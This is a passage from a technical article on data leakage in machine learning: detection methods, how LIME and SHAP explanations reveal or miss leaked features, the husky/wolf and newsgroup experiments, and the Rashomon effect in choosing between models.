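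This left patients whose only diagnosis was pneumonia with no diagnoses, although another field still indicated that the record concerned a medical condition and not, say, a bill. In the test data, every record with this combination was a pneumonia case. Rosset and colleagues estimate that such traces alone gave an AUC of 0.84. The runner-up in the contest scored 0.83 and the winners 0.88.

A modeller could have exploited the leak without noticing it. The team used the number of diagnosis codes as a numerical feature in a logistic regression, which gives each such feature a single weight, so each extra code raises or lowers the predicted risk by a fixed step. This model had an AUC of 0.80. When the team treated each number of codes as a separate category with its own weight, the model could give a high weight to records with no codes, and the AUC rose to 0.88. Many modellers would routinely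 make this change and welcome the higher AUC.

The team also reached 0.88 without any feature designed to capture the leak. It used a program that automatically combined information from the hospital's tables on stays, medication, diagnoses and patients. The program seems to have picked up traces left by removing the sign of pneumonia from the records. A developer can't find and remove this kind of leak by inspecting a single column.

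### Looking at the data and doubting good scores

Kaufman and colleagues also offer ways to detect leaks for modellers who have no control over how the data were collected. Two of those colleagues, Rosset and Perlich, had already described three such methods with others in the report on the medical contests. None requires an explanation of a model.

The first is exploratory data analysis, which means examining the data with few preconceptions, often in plots, and asking where any patterns come from. The team found both the patient-number leak and the faults in how diagnosis codes had been deleted this way. This method depends on someone looking in the right place. Perlich recalls that her team noticed the effect of the patient number "quite accidentally", and few modellers would think to examine a column that ought to be meaningless.

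Another way to find leakage is to be suspicious of results that are too good. Modellers should decide beforehand how well a reasonable model could do and investigate any that does much better or much worse. If they have no expectation, they can compare several models and look into large differences, such as the jump from 0.80 to 0.88 in the pneumonia contest. Perlich says that an AUC above 0.55 for predicting the stock market means something has gone wrong. A colleague at her company built a model that gave about 5% of people a more than 90% chance of clicking on an advertisement, and she knew that no one could predict clicks with such certainty. This check works best for large leaks in familiar problems. In KDD Cup 2008, the patient groups raised the score on the first task by less than 6%, which a modeller could easily attribute to a good new feature.

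The third way to find leakage is to bring the model as close as possible to real use early. Modellers can ask future users which data they will have at the time of a prediction, or run the model on live cases for a while and compare the results with the held-out score. A trial run may catch leaks that nobody thought of. But the results can take months, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that a trial in production doesn't help a scientist who wants to understand a process and has no product to deploy.

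### Checking dates, sources and duplicates

Where records carry dates, software can enforce the timing requirement. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) describes a procedure for predicting students' results from their activity in online course systems. If the prediction is due on day $t$, the program first deletes every later entry from each source, and only then combines the sources. This order is important because a total or average calculated beforehand could already include later entries. For each student $i$ and group of features $g$, the program also records the date of the latest entry it used,

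$$T_{i,g}^{(t)} = \max\{\tau(r) : r \text{ is an entry used to compute } g \text{ for student } i\}$$

where $\tau(r)$ is the date of entry $r$. If $T_{i,g}^{(t)}$ is later than $t$ for any student, the run stops. In its strict form the procedure leaves out any field whose dates can't show when the information became available.

*KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a system for detecting money laundering, uses property-based testing to find leakage. A program generates many different inputs and searches for one that breaks a stated rule, in this case that a feature must use only information available at the time of the payment. The tests found defects that review had missed, which suggests that reading the code carefully is not enough. However, the system's data were simulated, with about 1.6 million payments over 270 days.

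Splitting the data by time or source can also expose a leak, if the model does much worse than on a random split. However, a real change in the population can cause the same drop. Developers can split by source only if they know where each case came from. In KDD Cup 2008, the patient number was the only clue to the source, and a test on the largest group of patients could have counted only false alarms, because none of them had cancer.

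Duplicates are easier to look for. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) measured their effect in SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 code samples that researchers use to train models to spot passwords and access keys left in programs. The samples come from public code on GitHub, where programmers often copy from one another. Soltaniani and Ghafari compared the 200 characters before and after each possible secret, leaving out the secret itself, and found that 69.3% of these contexts were identical to at least one other.

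To find near duplicates, they compared the names and fixed values that appear in two contexts. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 when the sets are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common. Two contexts counted as near duplicates if this figure was above 0.8, and above 0.7 when repeated items were counted each time they occurred. Another 8.7% of the samples met this standard, which left only 22% that were unique.

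Soltaniani and Ghafari then trained four models on 23,352 of the samples and tested them in three ways: with all duplicates left in, with one copy kept of each exact duplicate, and on unique samples only. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guessing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 0.89 to 0.77 to 0.65. An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, fell from 0.92 to 0.82 to 0.77. GraphCodeBERT, a larger network already trained on millions of pieces of code, fell less, from 0.97 to 0.92 to 0.90.

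Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the drops in the scores. The models had different training data in the three tests, and unique samples may be harder for other reasons. Scanners in real use also process copied code, so the higher scores may be more realistic for a company that wants to check such code. But for a company that writes its own code, a score of 0.89 would be a poor guide to how well the random forest would work.

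### Checking the code

Some leaks are visible in the code that prepares the data. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), Yang and colleagues developed a static analysis, which examines code without running it, to detect leakage. They applied it to many public notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and notes. They found that leakage was common and often hard to spot by hand, because the data passed through many steps between loading and testing.

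*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this analysis into an extension for a popular code editor. The extension follows the training and test data through a notebook and marks lines with any of three errors. In overlap leakage, the code trains a model on data that include test cases. In preprocessing leakage, the code prepares the training and test sets together, for example by choosing features before the split. In multi-test leakage, the code uses the same test set repeatedly to compare models, so the best model's score is partly luck.

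The extension also suggests corrections. For preprocessing leakage, it moves the split to an earlier line and makes the program learn any transformation from the training data only. Repeated testing is harder to fix because the developer has to find new test data, so the tool only inserts a placeholder for it.

There is little evidence so far on how well the extension works in practice. Truong and colleagues tried it on 31 files and gave it to three student volunteers, who were very satisfied with it. The researchers did not measure its accuracy, relying instead on the results Yang's team had reported for the underlying analysis. They also warn that the automatic corrections may need checking by hand.

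Static analysis finds errors in the order of operations, mostly those in the first group of Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy. It cannot check what a column means or when someone filled it in, so a program that splits its data correctly but predicts sickness from the number of work days missed would pass without a warning.

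## How an explanation can expose a leaked feature

Feature attribution can alert a person to a leak that software can't recognise. If the list of features behind a prediction begins with the number of work days missed, a doctor may object at once. This depends on how the method produces the list and whether the leaked information has its own column in the data.

### How LIME explains one prediction

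LIME runs a model on new inputs and records the outputs, without needing access to the model's inner workings. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that a model may be too complex to summarise as a whole but still behave simply around a single case. LIME therefore alters the case many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

It starts by describing the case $x$ as a set of $m$ parts that a person can recognise, each either present (1) or absent (0). In a text the parts are words, even if the model works with numerical codes. In a picture they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The original case has all its parts, so its description $x'$ is a row of ones.

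LIME then produces perturbed samples, which are copies of the case with some parts missing. For each copy, it draws a random row $z'$ of zeros and ones, removes the parts marked 0 to get an altered input $z$, and runs the model to get $f(z)$. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants, that how parts are removed depends on the kind of data. A program can delete a word or paint over a patch of an image in an average colour, but a patient must have an age, so in a table LIME substitutes another value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe the default procedure, which divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal numbers of training cases. A feature counts as present if its new value falls in the same range as the original.

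Samples that resemble the original case count for more in the fit. The weight of a sample is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the original and the altered case. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

LIME then fits a linear model $g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + \dots + w_m z'_m$ to the samples. It looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the weighted squared loss

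$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

A document may contain hundreds of words, and nobody can take in hundreds of scores. LIME therefore limits the explanation to $K$ parts. The full problem is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if at most $K$ of the weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ differ from zero, and infinite otherwise. Trying every possible set of $K$ parts would take too long. LIME instead selects the parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then fits the weights of the selected parts by minimising the weighted squared loss. Those weights are the explanation. A positive weight means that the part pushed the model towards the prediction, and a negative weight means that it pushed the other way.

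### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the probability of breast cancer from three yes-or-no features. They are whether the patient number is low ($I$), whether the X-ray shows a dense mass ($M$) and whether the patient is over 60 ($A$). The model is

$$f = 0.05 + 0.60I + 0.10M + 0.05A + 0.10IM$$

The last term adds 0.10 when a patient has both a low number and a dense mass. For a patient with all three features, the model gives a probability of 0.90.

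Three features allow only eight combinations, so sampling is unnecessary. The table shows the model's output for each combination and the output of the linear model that best fits those eight outputs, weighted equally.

| Low number ($I$) | Dense mass ($M$) | Over 60 ($A$) | Model | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
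| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.875 |

With equal weights, each feature's score is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. The average output is 0.775 for the four patients with a low number and 0.125 for the other four, so the patient number scores 0.65. A dense mass scores 0.15 and age scores 0.05. Anyone who knows that hospitals assign patient numbers for administrative reasons will want to know why this feature has by far the highest score.

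The linear fit is off by 0.025 on every output because it can only add up separate effects. It cannot represent a bonus for having two features together, so it adds half of the bonus for each feature.

LIME's proximity weights would change the scores only slightly. If the squared distance is the number of features removed and $\sigma = 1$, the weights for removing none, one, two or three features are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The scores become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.05, and their ranking stays the same.

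### Shapley values

SHAP, the other method in common use, starts from the rule for dividing a team's winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Now add the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature joins. For a feature $j$ in a set $F$ of $m$ features, this is

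$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$ and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $j$.

The calculation needs a baseline, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. In this example, absent features are set to zero, so the baseline is a patient aged 60 or under with a high patient number and no dense mass. The model gives the baseline patient a probability of 0.05. Adding the low patient number raises the output by 0.60 if the dense mass has not yet been added and by 0.70 if it has. Each case occurs in half of the orders in which the features can be added, so the patient number's Shapley value is 0.65. The other two values are 0.15 and 0.05, the same as in the equal-weight linear fit. The three values sum to 0.85, which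 is the difference between the explained patient's probability of 0.90 and the baseline's 0.05.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A feature that is missing from the case gets no score. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination as before, the feature's score does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all of this. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make a linear fit like LIME's return the Shapley values:

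$$\pi(S) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|S|}\,|S|\,(m-|S|)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the full set and the empty set, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both.

The two methods do not always agree as closely as they do here. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which presents a framework covering 26 explanation methods, shows that equal weights produce Banzhaf values. These come from another rule in game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features instead of all orders in which features can be added. Both rules split a bonus for two features equally between them. But if the model added a further 0.12 for patients with all three features, each feature would receive 0.04 under Shapley values and only 0.03 under the equal-weight fit.

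The choice of baseline matters more for finding leaks. If the baseline patient also had a low patient number, that feature would score zero, the dense mass 0.20 and age 0.05. SHAP usually averages over a background sample of real cases instead of a single baseline. If a hospital drew that sample only from the treatment centre that the patients with low numbers came from, the explanation would not show the leak.

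### Would an explanation have exposed the patient number?

Ribeiro and colleagues argue for explanations using the example of a leaked patient number. They write that such a leak would be extremely hard to find from the predictions and the raw data, but much easier to find with an explanation, which would list the patient number among the reasons for a prediction. They did not test this on data with such a leak.

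The worked example supports them where the number has its own column and the model relies on it heavily. Their paper also contains a real case of this kind, with words as the features. A model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. These words are a spurious signal rather than a leak, but a reader would notice a leaked column in the same way. Ribeiro's team cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same collection of posts and did not notice the problem.

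The leak might have been visible in the raw data. In KDD Cup 2008, Perlich and colleagues found the pattern in a plot before they had any explanation of a model. An explanation can also list the patient number only if the model includes it, so a developer who leaves it out as meaningless will never see it there. The worked example makes the leak even easier to find because it already has a feature for low numbers, which means someone has thought of dividing the patients that way.

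Developers can also test an identifier directly. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), a study of public breast X-ray collections, reports training a simple classifier on the patient number alone. The researchers scored it on 1,107 breasts over 20 rounds of splitting the data, always keeping each patient's data together. If such a classifier does clearly better than chance, the number carries information about the diagnosis, whether or not a larger model would use it. The researchers added this check after one collection had passed their planned tests.

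Explanations are much less useful when the leak has no column of its own, as with the image features in KDD Cup 2008 that also revealed a patient's group. To see what LIME would do with a leak like that, suppose the hospital deletes the patient number and 60 unnamed image features $z_1, \dots, z_{60}$ take over its effect equally:

$$f = 0.05 + 0.01(z_1 + \dots + z_{60}) + 0.10M + 0.05A$$

A patient with every feature gets a probability of 0.80. The leak accounts for 0.60 of the 0.75 above the baseline, or 80%. But an explanation limited to six features would list the dense mass at 0.10, age at 0.05 and four image features at 0.01 each. Every score would be correct, and a doctor would probably approve of the list. Showing all 62 scores would reveal that the image features matter a great deal in total, but not that they matter because of where the patients came from, since a sound model would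 also use image features to find signs of a tumour.

Ribeiro's team tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses, but only where the model used few of them. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and restricted each model to at most ten words per review. LIME, which could also list ten words, found more than 90% of the words that the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can expose leaks that depend on a few named features, but the test doesn't show how it would handle a leak spread over dozens of features.

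Some patterns in pictures also cannot be expressed as patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The colour covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of a patch cannot explain the prediction. A difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-ray machines would cause the same problem.

### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise a faulty model from its explanations. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

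The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. The researchers then showed the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the patches that most influenced each prediction, and repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as a possible feature.

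| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably did help, since thirteen more students mentioned the background after seeing them. But the same students answered both times, and no separate group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that they had missed something. Nearly half had already mentioned snow the first time, although all of them had suggested other patterns too. The experiment also didn't include a sound model for comparison, so trust might have fallen partly because seeing any explanation made the students more critical.

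Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the task with separate groups. They used a similar set of pictures and recruited 242 people online, about 30 for each of eight conditions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without seeing explanations. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect model predictions so that participants could not succeed just by telling wolves from huskies. One group saw no explanations while studying. Another saw sham explanations, which were maps of the visually striking parts of each picture and had nothing to do with the model. Colin and colleagues point out that the original experiment lacked this sham control, which tests whether people simply pay more attention when a picture comes with an explanation.

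In the last round, the group without explanations predicted 62.9% of the model's answers correctly and the sham group 61.4%. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps reached 84.1%. Over the whole experiment, three of the six methods tested did significantly better than no explanation. LIME was not tested, but Occlusion, one of the three successful methods, also hides parts of the picture and records how the output changes. Its group reached 78.1%. These results make it more likely that the explanations themselves helped the students in the original experiment, though Colin's team measured understanding and did not ask about trust.

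When the model had to separate two similar species of fox, however, none of the six methods improved people's predictions. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model responds to, but not which property of that part matters. Snow is easy to recognise once a map highlights it, but a viewer can't tell from highlighted ears whether the model responded to their shape, length or colour. A heatmap that highlighted breast tissue in an X-ray could likewise fail to reveal that the model was responding to the texture produced by one hospital's machine.

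### Random samples and arbitrary settings

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. A developer can make the result repeatable by fixing the random number generator's seed, but the explanation will still depend on one arbitrary set of samples.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The data had eight features. A decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and three features determined the label within each group. Zhang's team trained a random forest on these data, chose one case from each group and ran LIME 100 times on each case. The three features that LIME selected varied from run to run. LIME also tended to select the features that divided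 the cases into groups, and often missed those that mattered within the case's own group. It did much better on one of the cases when the team reduced the spread of LIME's samples to a tenth of the default.

LIME can also be quite stable. Zhang's team found little variation when they explained a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial system for rating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran LIME five times for each of 120 people on a model that predicts income from 12 features. The typical correlation between two runs' feature rankings was 0.944, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.997 for a common approximation to Shapley values. Two LIME runs typically had the same three features at the top. Random variation is therefore unlikely to hide a leak as dominant as the patient number in the worked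 example, but a weaker leak might be listed in one run and missing from the next.

Even a stable explanation may describe the model poorly. In Patel's experiment, LIME's linear model typically accounted for only about 55% of the weighted variation in the real model's outputs around a case. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested showing users an estimate of this fit with each explanation so they could see when not to rely on it.

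A poor choice of width can remove an important feature altogether. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear and LIME uses enough samples, features that the model ignores get scores close to zero. Their example is a model with ten inputs that uses only two of them:

$$f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$$

With a width of 1, LIME gave the first feature a score of about 11.4, the second about −4.1 and the others roughly zero. It found the right features but made one look much more important than the other, although the model gives them equal weight. When the width was 0.53, the second feature's score fell to zero. If that feature had been the leaked one, the explanation would not have revealed it.

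Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), found that LIME can also produce misleading scores for models that divide the data into regions, as decision trees do, even with unlimited samples. There is no generally accepted way to choose the width, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still describes the choice as difficult, especially with many features. A developer looking for leaks can at least try several widths and check whether any feature appears or vanishes in the explanation.

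### Impossible cases and correlated features

LIME usually changes each feature without regard to the others, which can create cases that could never occur. In Patel's example, the model stored each occupation in its own yes-or-no column, so changing the columns separately would have produced people with two occupations or none. Patel avoided this by treating occupation as a single feature, but the method could still combine an occupation with an age or education that does not fit it. A model has not learned from impossible cases like these, so its output for them may be arbitrary, yet LIME includes that output in the fit. Patel also cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this weakness to produce harmless-looking explanations that hide a model's bias.

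The usual ways of computing Shapley values have the same weakness. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They developed a version of the calculation that accounts for the dependence. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that the usual calculation can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute. A leak can also be indirect. The model with 60 image features has no input for the patient's group, so an explanation can't give the group a score, even though those features reveal it.

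Correlation also makes it risky to treat an explanation as a complete list of leaks. Suppose the hospital's data contain a clinic code that reveals the same information as the patient number, and the model uses only the number. A faithful explanation will give the clinic code a score of zero, but if the developer deletes the number and retrains the model, the new model can use the code instead. If the original model had used both equally, each would have received about half the score and been easier to overlook. The developer therefore needs to explain the model again after every correction, and should find out why the number was informative.

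### What the viewer has to know

None of these methods can establish whether a feature is legitimate. In one of their simulations, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that users could recognise them. LIME did better than the alternatives at showing which predictions depended on those features. The simulation shows that an explanation can help someone who already knows which features to distrust, but working that out is the hardest part of finding a leak.

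Snow and patient numbers are easy to recognise because they are obviously unrelated to what the model predicts. Many leaked features are related to it, such as the drugs for high blood pressure in Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a model that predicts that condition. Those drugs would look reasonable in an explanation of the model.

We can change the worked example in the same way, so that $I$ records whether the patient has had a biopsy instead of whether the patient number is low. The scores are still 0.65, 0.15 and 0.05, but a biopsy is a sensible top reason to suspect cancer. To see the leak, the viewer has to know that this hospital orders biopsies only after a doctor reads the X-ray, and that it wants to use the model before then.

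## Choosing between models when test scores mislead

Developers usually train several models for a task and have to pick one to deploy. Picking the model with the best score on held-out data can go wrong in two ways. Several models may score equally well but perform differently in deployment, or a model may score best because it exploits a fault that the training and held-out data share. An explanation could help in either case by showing what each model relies on.

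### Many models with the same score

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) urged statisticians to stop relying exclusively on models of how the data arose, partly because several such models often fit the data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories.

Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest, even on test data. Breiman illustrates this with three equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so which variables seem important depends on which equation is chosen.

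More flexible models behave the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training examples, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, starting from different random weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that this means statisticians cannot determine which model generated the data. A developer who only wants good predictions may not care, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Breiman also suggested combining many competing models instead of choosing one. He cites a study of toxic chemicals in which a combination of logistic regressions was more stable than a single one and more accurate on test data. But combining models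 does not remove a fault they all share.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Later researchers measured how far equally accurate models differ in other respects, such as fairness. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such differences can affect how well models work in deployment. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. If $R(f)$ is a model's expected error on cases like the training data and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest error that any model in the class $\mathcal{F}$ achieves, these models form the set

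$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon\}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The procedure returns one member of this set more or less arbitrarily. Some members may work well on new kinds of data and others badly, but the held-out score can't tell the developer which is which.

To find out whether this happens in practice, D'Amour's team trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They gave the copies stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not cover. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on the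 altered ones.

The team found a similar pattern in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The AUC of ten copies varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera set had 287 images and the standard set had 3,712, but the team's statistical test indicated that sample size did not easily explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for a system that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this.

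In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 language models on identifying which of two people a pronoun referred to. All the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers then changed the pronoun's gender in sentences that mentioned a profession and recorded how the answers shifted. Across the models, the correlation between these shifts and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not rely on gender noticeably more or less, so a developer could have chosen a less stereotyped model with almost no loss of accuracy.

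The developer would first have to suspect that gender mattered. An explanation could raise that suspicion by listing "she" among the reasons for an answer. But an explanation would probably not have helped with the photographs, because pixelation, like a sepia tint, affects the whole picture.

### A worse model with a better score

In the newsgroup data that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the wrong model scores higher on held-out data. Besides header words such as "Posting" and "Host", the posts contain the names of frequent contributors. Ribeiro explains in Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME* that the name "Keith" appears in 12% of the atheism posts, and that nobody called Keith posted in the Christianity group. A model can therefore classify any post that mentions Keith without learning anything about religion.

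The researchers trained one model on the original posts and another of the same type on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of these words by hand. To test how well each had learned the subject, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity from online directories.

| Model | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
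| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by the held-out score would choose the original model, which does only slightly better than guessing on the web pages. The cleaned model does better there but still gets almost a third of the pages wrong. But if the developer only wanted to sort more posts from the same two newsgroups in the same period, the original model would be the right choice, since Keith would still be posting.

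### Picking a varied set of cases

To show people a varied set of explained predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues use an algorithm called SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"). It first runs LIME on every available case, which produces a table $W$ whose entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of case $i$. For text, the overall importance of a feature is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

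so a word that matters in many posts gets a high value. The coverage of a set of cases $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each feature counts only once. If people have time to review $B$ cases, SP-LIME looks for the set of $B$ cases with the greatest coverage.

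Suppose there are four posts, and every word in an explanation has a weight of 1.

| Post | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "Bible" | "Keith" | Coverage on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.56 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

SP-LIME picks post B first because it has the highest coverage. Posts A and C would then add nothing, since B already covers all their words, while D would add 2.00 to the coverage. With a budget of two, SP-LIME shows B and D, which cover all five words. Someone who took the two posts with the highest coverage would pick B and either A or C, and would miss "Keith".

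Finding the best set takes too long when there are many cases, so SP-LIME adds one case at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This shortcut guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Explaining every case first can be slow. Ribeiro's team took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a large random forest on a laptop, but about ten minutes for one from a large image network. A thousand explanations would therefore take up to 50 minutes for the forest and about a week for the network. The method also requires features that recur from case to case, as words do. Patches of a photograph have no obvious counterparts in the next one, a problem the team left for later work. In the interview, Ribeiro says he had not yet worked out how to pick cases when one class is rare, as in fraud detection, or when some mistakes are much more serious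 than others.

### What the crowd workers chose

Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between the two newsgroup models. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six posts, with both models' explanations of up to six words side by side, and then said which model they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers randomised the order of the posts and the position of the models.

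Each of the four conditions had 100 workers. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one after another until the prediction changes. The posts were either random or chosen by the coverage procedure. Workers in all four conditions were good at identifying the cleaned model. They did much better with posts chosen for coverage than with random posts, and LIME did better than the greedy method with both types of selection. LIME with posts chosen for coverage gave the best results.

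In an earlier experiment, the researchers simulated a similar choice between models with nearly equal validation scores, using the book and DVD reviews. They added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data (the held-out part used to compare the models), each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the final test data, each appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped predict the class. They trained pairs of random forests until they found pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%.

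A simulated user then looked at explanations of a few validation cases and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them as untrustworthy. The program counted how many of each model's predictions depended on the marked features and chose the model with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME's explanations led to the better forest more often than the greedy method's did, while a third explanation method did barely better than chance. Showing the user varied cases improved LIME's results further, especially when the user saw only a few.

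This simulation, like the one with randomly marked features, assumes that users already know which features to distrust. The validation set also held only 320 reviews, so two forests within 0.1% of each other must have made the same number of mistakes. But a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on 320 cases, so some of the tied forests probably differed in accuracy, and a larger validation set would have revealed this.

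### Removing the bad words

Ribeiro's team also asked whether non-experts could repair the worse newsgroup model. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with ten words explaining the model's prediction for each post, and marked the words that the model should not use. The researchers retrained the model once per worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked, which gave ten new models. Five more workers then examined each of these, producing 50 models, and a final round produced 250. None of the workers knew that the web pages existed.

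Average accuracy on the web pages rose as the workers removed words, and it rose more when SP-LIME picked the posts than when they were picked at random. A worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so the three rounds that produced each final model took just under 11 minutes. All 310 sessions would have taken about 19 hours in total, but a developer would need only one three-round path. Workers removed about 200 words per path with SP-LIME and 157 with random posts. Of those 200 words, 174 were each selected by at least half of the workers, and 68 were selected by all of them.

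Ribeiro and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. It also shows that the words were easy to recognise for anyone who knows what the two groups discuss.

### Would people have chosen as well without explanations?

Every worker in the newsgroup experiments saw explanations, so the results don't show how well people would have done with only the posts and predictions. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) criticises an earlier experiment with this design for the same lack of a comparison group and for not reporting significance tests.

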